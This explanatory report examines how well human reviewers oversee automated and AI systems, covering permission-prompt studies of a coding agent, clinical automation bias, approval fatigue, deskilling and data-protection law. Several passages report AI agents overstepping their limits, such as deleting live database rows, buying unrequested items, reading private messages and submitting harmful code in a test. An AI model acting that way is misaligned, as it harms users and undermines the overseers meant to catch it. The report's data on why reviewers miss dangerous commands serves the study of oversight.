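A reviewer may also deter mistakes and abuse. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) argues that a person who will bear the consequences of a system's harmful mistakes has an incentive to minimise them. An official who wanted to misuse a system might also hesitate if a colleague had to sign the result. The catch rate would not reflect this benefit, because the abuse would never happen, but the error rate *p* would be lower. However, this kind of deterrence depends on the reviewer having the power to stop a decision, because punishing someone who lacks that power does not give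 it to them.

Affected people may also need someone to appeal to. The GDPR gives people subject to significant automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The ICO has warned that these safeguards cannot be token gestures either. Crick treats contestability as a separate test, alongside controllability and authority.

A weak reviewer may do more good by reviewing appeals than by checking every decision, because people are more likely to contest decisions that are wrong. If 30 per cent of contested decisions were wrong, the weaker reviewer from the table, with the same catch and false override rates, would reduce that to 26.6 per cent. The catch rate might also rise, because the applicant can supply missing information, such as a payslip showing that the income was monthly.

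A weak reviewer can also make a bad system easier to adopt. Wilson and colleagues quote the researcher Ben Green, who argues that human oversight policies let government agencies use flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. If an agency would have rejected an algorithm without the promise of human review, a test should compare the reviewed algorithm with how the agency would otherwise have made the decisions, not with the same algorithm unreviewed.

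### How token humans and automation surprises are related

An automation surprise requires an expectation of what the system will do, so it can happen to an engaged pilot. A token reviewer who does not read the cases may never form that expectation, and so may never notice anything surprising.

| | Surprised | Not surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged overseer | A pilot watching the altitude sees the aircraft fail to level off | A pilot sees an unwanted mode change on the display and corrects it |
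| Token human | A reviewer confirms a rejection unread and learns of the mistake when the applicant complains | A reviewer confirms a wrong rejection and never finds out |

Token humans who are never surprised are the hardest to detect, because they have nothing to report. A low number of reported surprises can therefore mean either that a system behaves as expected or that nobody is paying attention.

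Surprises can lead to token review. After an agent does something unexpected, an organisation may require approval for many more actions. If most of these are harmless, users develop approval fatigue, a loss of attention from answering too many requests, and start approving without reading. People might also stop trying to predict a system that keeps surprising them. A single surprise seems unlikely to have this effect on pilots, since most in the Dutch survey said their trust in the automation had not changed. But pilots can take the controls, whereas a clerk who cannot change a model's decisions has less reason to keep working out how it behaves.

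Token review also makes later surprises more likely. Reviewers who have stopped reading no longer update their mental models, so they are unprepared when the system does something they cannot ignore, and they may have lost the skill to take over. Users can also cause the surprise themselves. The programmer had written a rule allowing Python commands to avoid constant prompts, and that old rule later let a script run unreviewed in manual mode.

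## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

Researchers have measured reviewers' catch rates by planting errors in coding sessions, heart recordings, mammograms and simulated errands. The reviewers caught between about one in seven and three in five of these errors.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested whether its classifier was safer than people answering permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew the study was an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

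The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same set (89 per cent). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table follow from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
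| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command, together they would have stopped 943 instead of the classifier's 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers caught 6 of the classifier's 116 misses, or about 5 per cent. If their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that got past the classifier therefore seem to have been harder for people too, which makes a person a weaker backup than the testers' overall catch rate suggests. But six catches are too few for a precise figure, and Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, so the 116 misses could come from a handful of commands that many testers saw.

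The testers were working on unfamiliar code they would never have to maintain. They had no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that commands in a test environment were harmless. Developers working on their own projects might catch more errors. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study measures the group's average but reveals little about how individuals differ. Every tester might notice one dangerous command in seven, or one tester in seven might notice nearly all of them while the others notice none. In the second case, an employer could do much better by choosing reviewers carefully. The published results also include no false override rate for either the testers or the classifier. A classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones, but it would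 be useless because it would also block every safe one.

Anthropic, which sells the product, also studied real sessions from May and June 2026. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is some evidence that the laboratory result carries over to real work. However, users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes, so the manually approved sessions may have involved riskier work.

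### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Anthropic reports that people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. It suspects that many users approve prompts by reflex, although it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

The contrast makes it unlikely that users simply accept whatever Claude puts in front of them, but it doesn't show that they read plans 13 times as carefully as commands. A user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design or have thought of another requirement, while a routine command offers less to disagree with. People who ask for a plan may also be more inclined to review one. Neither percentage is a catch rate, because nobody knows how many of the plans or commands were bad.

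Commands can also be harder to judge than plans, which are written in ordinary language. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to approve running a Python setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. The prompt doesn't show that code, so reading it more carefully wouldn't help a reviewer judge the command.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, supports the idea that the same person can be careful with one kind of review and careless with another. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67 per cent, and the difference could be due to chance.

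The developers' reasons for interrupting an agent may partly explain this. Sixty-five per cent interrupted because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. They seem to watch mainly for work that strays from the task, which is easier to see in a plan than in a single command.

Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers were volunteers reporting their own behaviour, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

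### Doctors with a failing AI

Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command, but a reviewer may instead face a reliable system that gradually becomes unreliable. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated this with 48 physicians, including 18 in their final year of medical school. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of AI recommendations. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations to control how many were wrong.

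The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI was right about nine in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block, the sound and the picture on the screen also came from different recordings, as an extra sign that something was broken.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5 per cent) reported noticing that the system had become less reliable, even though it had been wrong ten times in a row. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18 (37.5 per cent).

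Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the physicians' 58 per cent accuracy there is also the rate at which they caught errors. That is far higher than the rate for Anthropic's testers, but there were only two possible answers, so someone guessing at random would catch half.

Whether the physicians' oversight counts as successful depends on what it is compared with. In the last three blocks, they did better than the AI, so they corrected some of its errors. But they did worse than physicians who judged the same recordings without help, so a hospital would have been better off without the AI. In the first block, they scored below the AI's 90 per cent and would have done better to accept all its recommendations.

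Half of the physicians had to record their own answer before they saw the recommendation. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to stop the recommendation from shaping a person's judgement before they have formed one. The researchers expected it to help, but in the last block the physicians who answered first got 52 per cent right, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first.

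The accuracy of the physicians' initial answers stayed about the same throughout the experiment, so they had not become worse at hearing murmurs, but they gave up correct answers when the AI disagreed. Their confidence in their initial answers also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians who had heard about the 96 per cent accuracy took disagreement as a sign that they themselves were wrong.

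The groups differed by little more than one recording in ten, and each had 24 physicians, so the result is weak evidence that judging first does harm. It is better evidence that judging first is not enough to protect people from a failing system. The physicians also had no patient to examine, and a real system might fail more slowly or less obviously.

### Automation bias

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output despite evidence against it. It can affect skilled, well-rested reviewers, even on the first case they see.

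Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas. Doctors treated fictional patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as highly or slightly sensitive to a treatment. In the first experiment, the treatment worked moderately well for both groups, but the doctors judged it highly effective for the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and moderately effective for the others. In the second, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, and the doctors still made the same mistake.

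The doctors had the evidence, so missing information cannot explain the result. Their own decisions may have made it worse. They gave more doses to the patients the AI had labeled highly sensitive, so they would have seen more recoveries after treatment in that group. Those recoveries could seem to confirm the label even though it was wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

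| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct, and experience made a difference only when it was wrong. A hospital that checked its radiologists' accuracy while the AI was working well would therefore learn little about who could catch its errors. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly. However, these readings were done for an experiment and did not affect any patient's care.

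### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue should get worse as reviewers handle more requests, even if they don't especially trust the system. Anthropic's testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's performance did not change with session length.

Fatigue may not explain all of that fall. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have included more people who click quickly. Fatigue also cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early on. If all 1,053 testers had performed at the early rate, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143.

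Evidence from real work covers much longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents, over 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on particular lines of code. The approval rate for human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient towards all code. Smaller submissions do not explain the rise either, because the agents' submissions did not shrink.

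But the study did not plant errors, so it cannot show that the reviewers missed more of them. Later submissions may have been better even if they were the same size, and experienced reviewers may have learned which tasks an agent does well. Another study of reviewers, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found a steady rise in approvals. Its researchers expected the language of the reviews to deteriorate, as it might if people were writing them without much thought, but it did not.

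A quick approval can also be a deliberate choice. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people said they checked an AI's work less closely when little depended on it or when they were short of time. Others realised only later that they had stopped paying attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. This matters for products that ask for permission less often because a user has approved earlier requests.

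Saving attention for important requests makes sense if the reviewer can recognise them at a glance. Anthropic described its planted commands as clearly dangerous, but most of the testers approved them.

### Loss of skill

An alert and sceptical reviewer may still miss an error because they no longer know how to recognise it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that prolonged use of AI systems weakens the skills that overseers need. To test this, researchers have to compare people's unaided work before and after a period of using AI.

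In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied whether routinely using AI affected how well 19 Polish endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, worked without it. In a colonoscopy, they look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. HMP Global Learning Network reports that before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. After they began using it routinely, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without it. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

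The study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI, so another change between the periods may have contributed to the decline. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused it.

A Norwegian trial did not find one. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

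| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on. Their detection rate was also higher afterwards than at the start, but this was largely because the three who had found polyps least often did few colonoscopies in the last phase. Once the researchers took account of which doctor did each colonoscopy, almost no difference remained. The experienced doctors' detection rate did not change significantly at any stage. Pedersen and colleagues therefore found neither a loss of skill nor a lasting improvement.

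Chance is unlikely to account for the whole difference between the two studies. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower after exposure to AI. In Norway, the odds of finding a polyp were 5 per cent lower after the AI was removed, with a plausible range from 18 per cent lower to 11 per cent higher. The studies counted different growths, and the Norwegian doctors did only about 134 colonoscopies each with the AI, which may be too few for their skills to fade.

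Neither study measured how well the doctors caught the AI's errors. A doctor who finds fewer growths without AI would presumably also notice fewer of the growths that the AI misses. The evidence so far for lasting skill loss is weaker than the evidence that people accept wrong suggestions from AI.

### Where people add accuracy

People have stopped serious errors outside the laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, a human reviewer refused harmful code that an agent had submitted to a public software project during an AISI test. But to learn how often review works, researchers also have to count the errors that people let through.

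Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people with no background in software supervise a simulated agent through a day of errands. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1 per cent of the actions the task required.

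These amateurs caught more than four times the share that Anthropic's professionals did. One likely reason is that the prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. The participants also answered only 18 prompts, so they had little time to get tired. And some of their misses may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling.

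Another possible reason is that errors were much more common. The table compares the experiments on this point.

| Experiment | Wrong outputs each reviewer saw | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 1 in a whole session | 13.6% |
| Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists | 12 of 50 | 20 to 46%, depending on experience |
| Yan's participants who approved every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
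| Schlicker and colleagues' physicians, last block | 10 of 10 | 58% |

Reviewers caught the smallest share of errors where errors were rarest, as research on vigilance would predict. But the tasks in the four experiments differ in too many other ways to establish the pattern. If the pattern is real, experiments with many planted errors overstate the share of errors a reviewer would catch in a system that seldom fails.

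False overrides also matter more when errors are rare. Yan's participants wrongly blocked 5.9 per cent of the required actions. If wrongly blocking an action counts the same as missing an overreach, reviewers with these rates reduce total errors only when more than about 9 per cent of an agent's actions are overreach.

A much larger body of research compares people and AI working together with each working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, which means the average person with AI would outperform roughly 70 per cent of people working alone.

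Only 171 of the results also included a measurement of the AI alone. In these, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Adding an AI therefore usually helps the person, but the pair often does worse than the stronger of the two would alone.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises an earlier meta-analysis by the same team, which mostly covered older kinds of AI. When people were better at a task than the AI, the two together usually did better than either alone. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's own. Reviewers are therefore most likely to improve accuracy on tasks they could do better than the AI, and there are fewer of these as models improve.

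These averages cover very different tasks, including creative work, and many of the studies did not ask anyone to check an AI's decisions. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results for the 2026 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. Their finding still matches that of the earlier analysis, which used almost entirely different studies.

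How people work with the AI also seems to matter. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who worked with an AI interactively improved by 16 to 24 percentage points, and they gained even on problems the AI could not solve alone. In a second set of data, where people only received the AI's advice, they gained nothing when the AI was wrong. A loan officer who confirms or rejects a finished recommendation is in much the same position as the people who only received advice.

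*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies in the earlier meta-analysis and found that most also gave participants little chance to learn, because they did not tell them whether their decisions had been right. Results were somewhat better in the studies that gave this feedback. AI explanations were associated with better results when participants received feedback and worse results when they did not. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing to someone who has never seen the AI's explanations turn out to be wrong.

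## What the law requires of the reviewer, and who is blamed

An employer that uses software to reject job applicants has different legal duties depending on whether a person took a real part in each decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. But Article 22 does not apply if someone properly reviews the decision before it takes effect.

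Organisations therefore have a reason to add a reviewer even if the reviewer improves nothing. The European guidelines that introduced the phrase "token gesture" are meant to remove that reason by requiring a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

### How far a signature counts in Europe

Sometimes the decision is in effect made before the reviewer sees it. Baum and Laux cite the case of SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells credit scores to lenders, who make the final decision on each loan. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score therefore cannot rely on a clerk's signature to show that a human made the decision.

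In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom the ride-hailing company Uber had dismissed for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it had not shown their part to be much more than symbolic. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for deactivating drivers' accounts without human review. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and removed them permanently if the ratings stayed low.

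Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered the years 2018 to 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

### The UK's new wording

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, such as a score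 for how well a candidate suits a job.

The law now restricts solely automated decisions less than it did. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO as describing a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation may make most significant decisions automatically if it informs the people affected, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

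A token reviewer is therefore less useful to a UK organisation than to an EU one, because having one usually only lets the UK organisation avoid providing the safeguards. The exception is sensitive data, where a decision without meaningful human involvement may still be unlawful.

The ICO set out how it interprets the new wording in draft guidance on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

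- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria cover information, competence and authority, which are three of the five conditions for effective oversight. They do not cover how long the reviewer has for each case, or what happens to a reviewer who often disagrees with the system. The ICO says the list is not exhaustive, so it could still object to an impossible quota.

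Under the draft, the reviewer should also apply the criteria to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Typing in the data does not count as involvement. Neither does designing the system, because that happens long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person. The organisation should record what the reviewer did.

Only some of this is a legal requirement. Rijo (2026) notes in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the ICO uses "must", "should" and "could" to separate legal requirements from good practice. In the draft, involvement "must" be active and come before the organisation applies the decision, but the five criteria come under "should". An employer that ignored one of these criteria would not automatically have broken the law.

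The guidance was still not final in late 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the previous version available until the new one is ready. The regulator became the Information Commission on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026) but still uses the initials ICO. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The final text and the evidence on AI agents that the ICO collected in October and November will both inform a statutory code of practice.

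### One hiring round

This case adds invented numbers to one of the ICO's examples. A retailer receives 1,000 applications, and a tool marks 150 of them green, 250 amber and 600 red. The hiring manager has taken a course on the tool, can see every score and application, and may advance or reject anyone, but she has only a few days.

| Candidates | Number | What the manager does | Solely automated? |
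|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 150 | Reads the application and CV, then decides | No |
| Amber, read | 100 | Reads the application and CV, then decides | No |
| Amber, unread | 150 | Rejects on the score | Yes |
| Red | 600 | Glances at the score and rejects | Yes |

The manager clicked a button for each of the 1,000 candidates, but 750 of them received a solely automated decision. She has the authority and competence to review all 1,000 applications, so a description of her job would not show which decisions were solely automated.

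In the EU, the retailer would need one of the three exceptions for the 750 rejections. Its best argument would be that automatic sifting was necessary before it could offer anyone a contract. Under the European guidelines, this may be true for an employer with tens of thousands of applications, but the argument is much weaker with 1,000. In the UK, the retailer could reject all 750 automatically, as long as it provided the safeguards and the tool did not use sensitive data.

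The UK retailer can also choose to make the review meaningful. If the manager needs three minutes for each application, reading the other 750 would take her 37.5 hours. If the retailer offers the safeguards instead and 5 per cent of the rejected candidates ask for a human to look again, she would have about 38 reviews, which would take just under two hours at the same pace. Even if each contested case took five times as long, the safeguards would take less of her time.

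EPIC (2026), a US privacy organisation that commented on the draft, points out that this arrangement puts the burden on rejected people. They have to learn the procedure, gather evidence and wait for an answer, and by then the employer may have given the job to someone else. EPIC also fears a loophole in which a person presses a button while the system makes every meaningful decision. The ICO's position already closes this loophole on paper, since a manager who simply applies the score is not meaningfully involved. But the employer is the first to judge whether its own review is meaningful, and a rejected candidate cannot see how long anyone spent on the application.

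The legal test and the test by effect can also give different results. If the manager checked a random 50 of the red applications, 700 candidates would still have received a solely automated decision, but the retailer could estimate from that sample how many good candidates the tool rejects. A manager who carefully read all 1,000 applications could meet the ICO's criteria and still miss most of the tool's errors, as reviewers in several experiments did.

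### What the ICO found at some 30 employers

The ICO's example came from its own inquiries. It spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. A note by the law firm A&O Shearman, *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*, gives the number as over 30. The results appeared on the same day as the draft guidance.

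Most of the employers believed that their tools only supported decisions. They told the ICO that hiring managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select by hand the candidates who went forward. But they could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. It concluded that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

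Candidates in the same hiring round could therefore be treated differently. A manager considered the answers of those who scored well, while someone clicked to reject the others without considering the decision. This is a problem for a safeguard against machine error, because a good candidate whom the tool wrongly scores low is the one who needs the review.

The ICO did not publish how many of the employers had this problem, and there were too few employers to represent the whole economy. But its finding casts doubt on two other figures. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that only 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digital personal data said they made automated decisions in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" and infers that true automated decision-making is rare because people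 remain involved. If other organisations misjudge their reviewers as these employers did, the 1 per cent figure is too low. The assessment also cites a government survey in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said that they checked its outputs, and they may have misjudged their checks in the same way.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

A person's involvement can take a decision outside data protection law's rules on automated decisions, while the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act's high-risk list includes tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates.

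Article 14 requires the supplier to enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, stop the system safely and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

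The table compares the three sets of rules for an employer with a high-risk hiring tool.

| Rules | If review is meaningful | If review is a token |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | The restriction does not apply | The employer needs one of three exceptions |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | The safeguards are not required | The employer must provide the safeguards |
| AI Act oversight duties | The duties apply | The duties apply, and the employer has probably breached them |

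Baum and Laux also argue that the two EU laws put the person in different positions. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person in the loop, whereas Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 concerns a person on the loop. But Article 14 also requires people in the loop for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it.

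Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The proposal set final deadlines of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, writes that most global companies will have to comply by December 2027.

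Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) that the Act does not adequately recognise how often oversight fails. They say it presumes "almost superhuman capacities" in the people who must monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and decide when to stop a system. They want evidence about the quality, timing and expertise of human input rather than an assumption that it works.

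One reply is that Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*, rather than presuming that they can. A supplier whose system nobody can oversee therefore fails the requirement, however many overseers its customers appoint. On that reading, the list of abilities sets a standard for the system as much as for the person. Baum and Laux's emphasis on a real capacity to intervene supports this reading.

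The reply works only if somebody measures effectiveness. An employer can document that its staff attended a course on automation bias far more easily than it can show that they resist it, and people in experiments have accepted wrong suggestions even with the contrary evidence in front of them. Schwemer and Koivisto will have been right if regulators accept certificates of attendance, but the list could have real force if regulators ask how often reviewers catch errors. The duties have not yet taken effect for uses such as hiring, so there is no enforcement record to show which evidence regulators will accept.

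### Pressing the button on a weapon

Data protection law concerns people who sign decisions, and diplomats have debated a similar problem with people who fire weapons. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing for delegates to UN talks on autonomous weapons, starts from two premises. The first is that a machine applying force without any human control is broadly considered unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have substantive control.

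Under the second premise, control depends on more than who performs the last action. Roff and Moyes also require predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to act in time, and accountability. The information must cover the outcome the user wants, how the technology works and the place where it will operate. A soldier might know a weapon thoroughly and still lack control if nobody has told them that civilians have moved into the area.

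After more than a dozen years of talks, states have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, blames this partly on the word "meaningful". Some people take it to mean a hand on the trigger, and others would count an engineer who programmed the targeting years before. UK data protection guidance would not count that engineer's equivalent in hiring, because designing a hiring tool is not involvement in a decision about a candidate.

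He also objects that the standard is too passive. A user could have every means of control, including a switch to stop the weapon, and no obligation to use them. He proposes "mindful" control, in which the user is present, conscious and undistracted, and suggests that investigators apply this test after an incident to assess whether the user was attentive.

Roff and Moyes anticipated some of the vagueness, since they describe "meaningful" mainly as a sign that states still have to agree on the content. "Mindful" is more specific about the user's state of mind, but it would be hard to verify before anything has gone wrong. It also largely leaves out whether the employer or the manufacturer made attention possible. An inquiry that considered only whether the operator was attentive could blame someone whose task no one could have done well for long.

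### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this danger the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes.

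Her claim applies only when people assign responsibility to someone who had limited control over what an automated system did. It does not imply that operators are always innocent. To apply it to a particular case, one has to establish how much control the person had and whether the blame they received was out of proportion to it.

A token reviewer can easily be blamed for someone else's decision. If a hiring manager's employer gave her three days to review 1,000 applications and then disciplined her for rejecting a good candidate, she would be blamed for her employer's decision about how to staff the review.

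### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time the classification changed, so it never predicted her path correctly. Its designers had not planned for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software detected an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. It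 did not alert the driver until that second had passed, 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

Vasquez looked down repeatedly during the trip. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and did not look up until about one second before it. Her personal phone was streaming a television show. She later said she had only been listening to the show and had been checking work messages on another phone, but the board concluded that her personal phone had distracted her.

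The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour, or 19 metres per second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 29 metres before braking, and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 26. By this rough calculation, the driver would have needed to see Herzberg at least 55 metres away, or 2.9 seconds before the impact, to stop in time. The alert sounded when the car was about 4 metres from her, which was too late to help any driver. A driver watching the road might have stopped without it. The board found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

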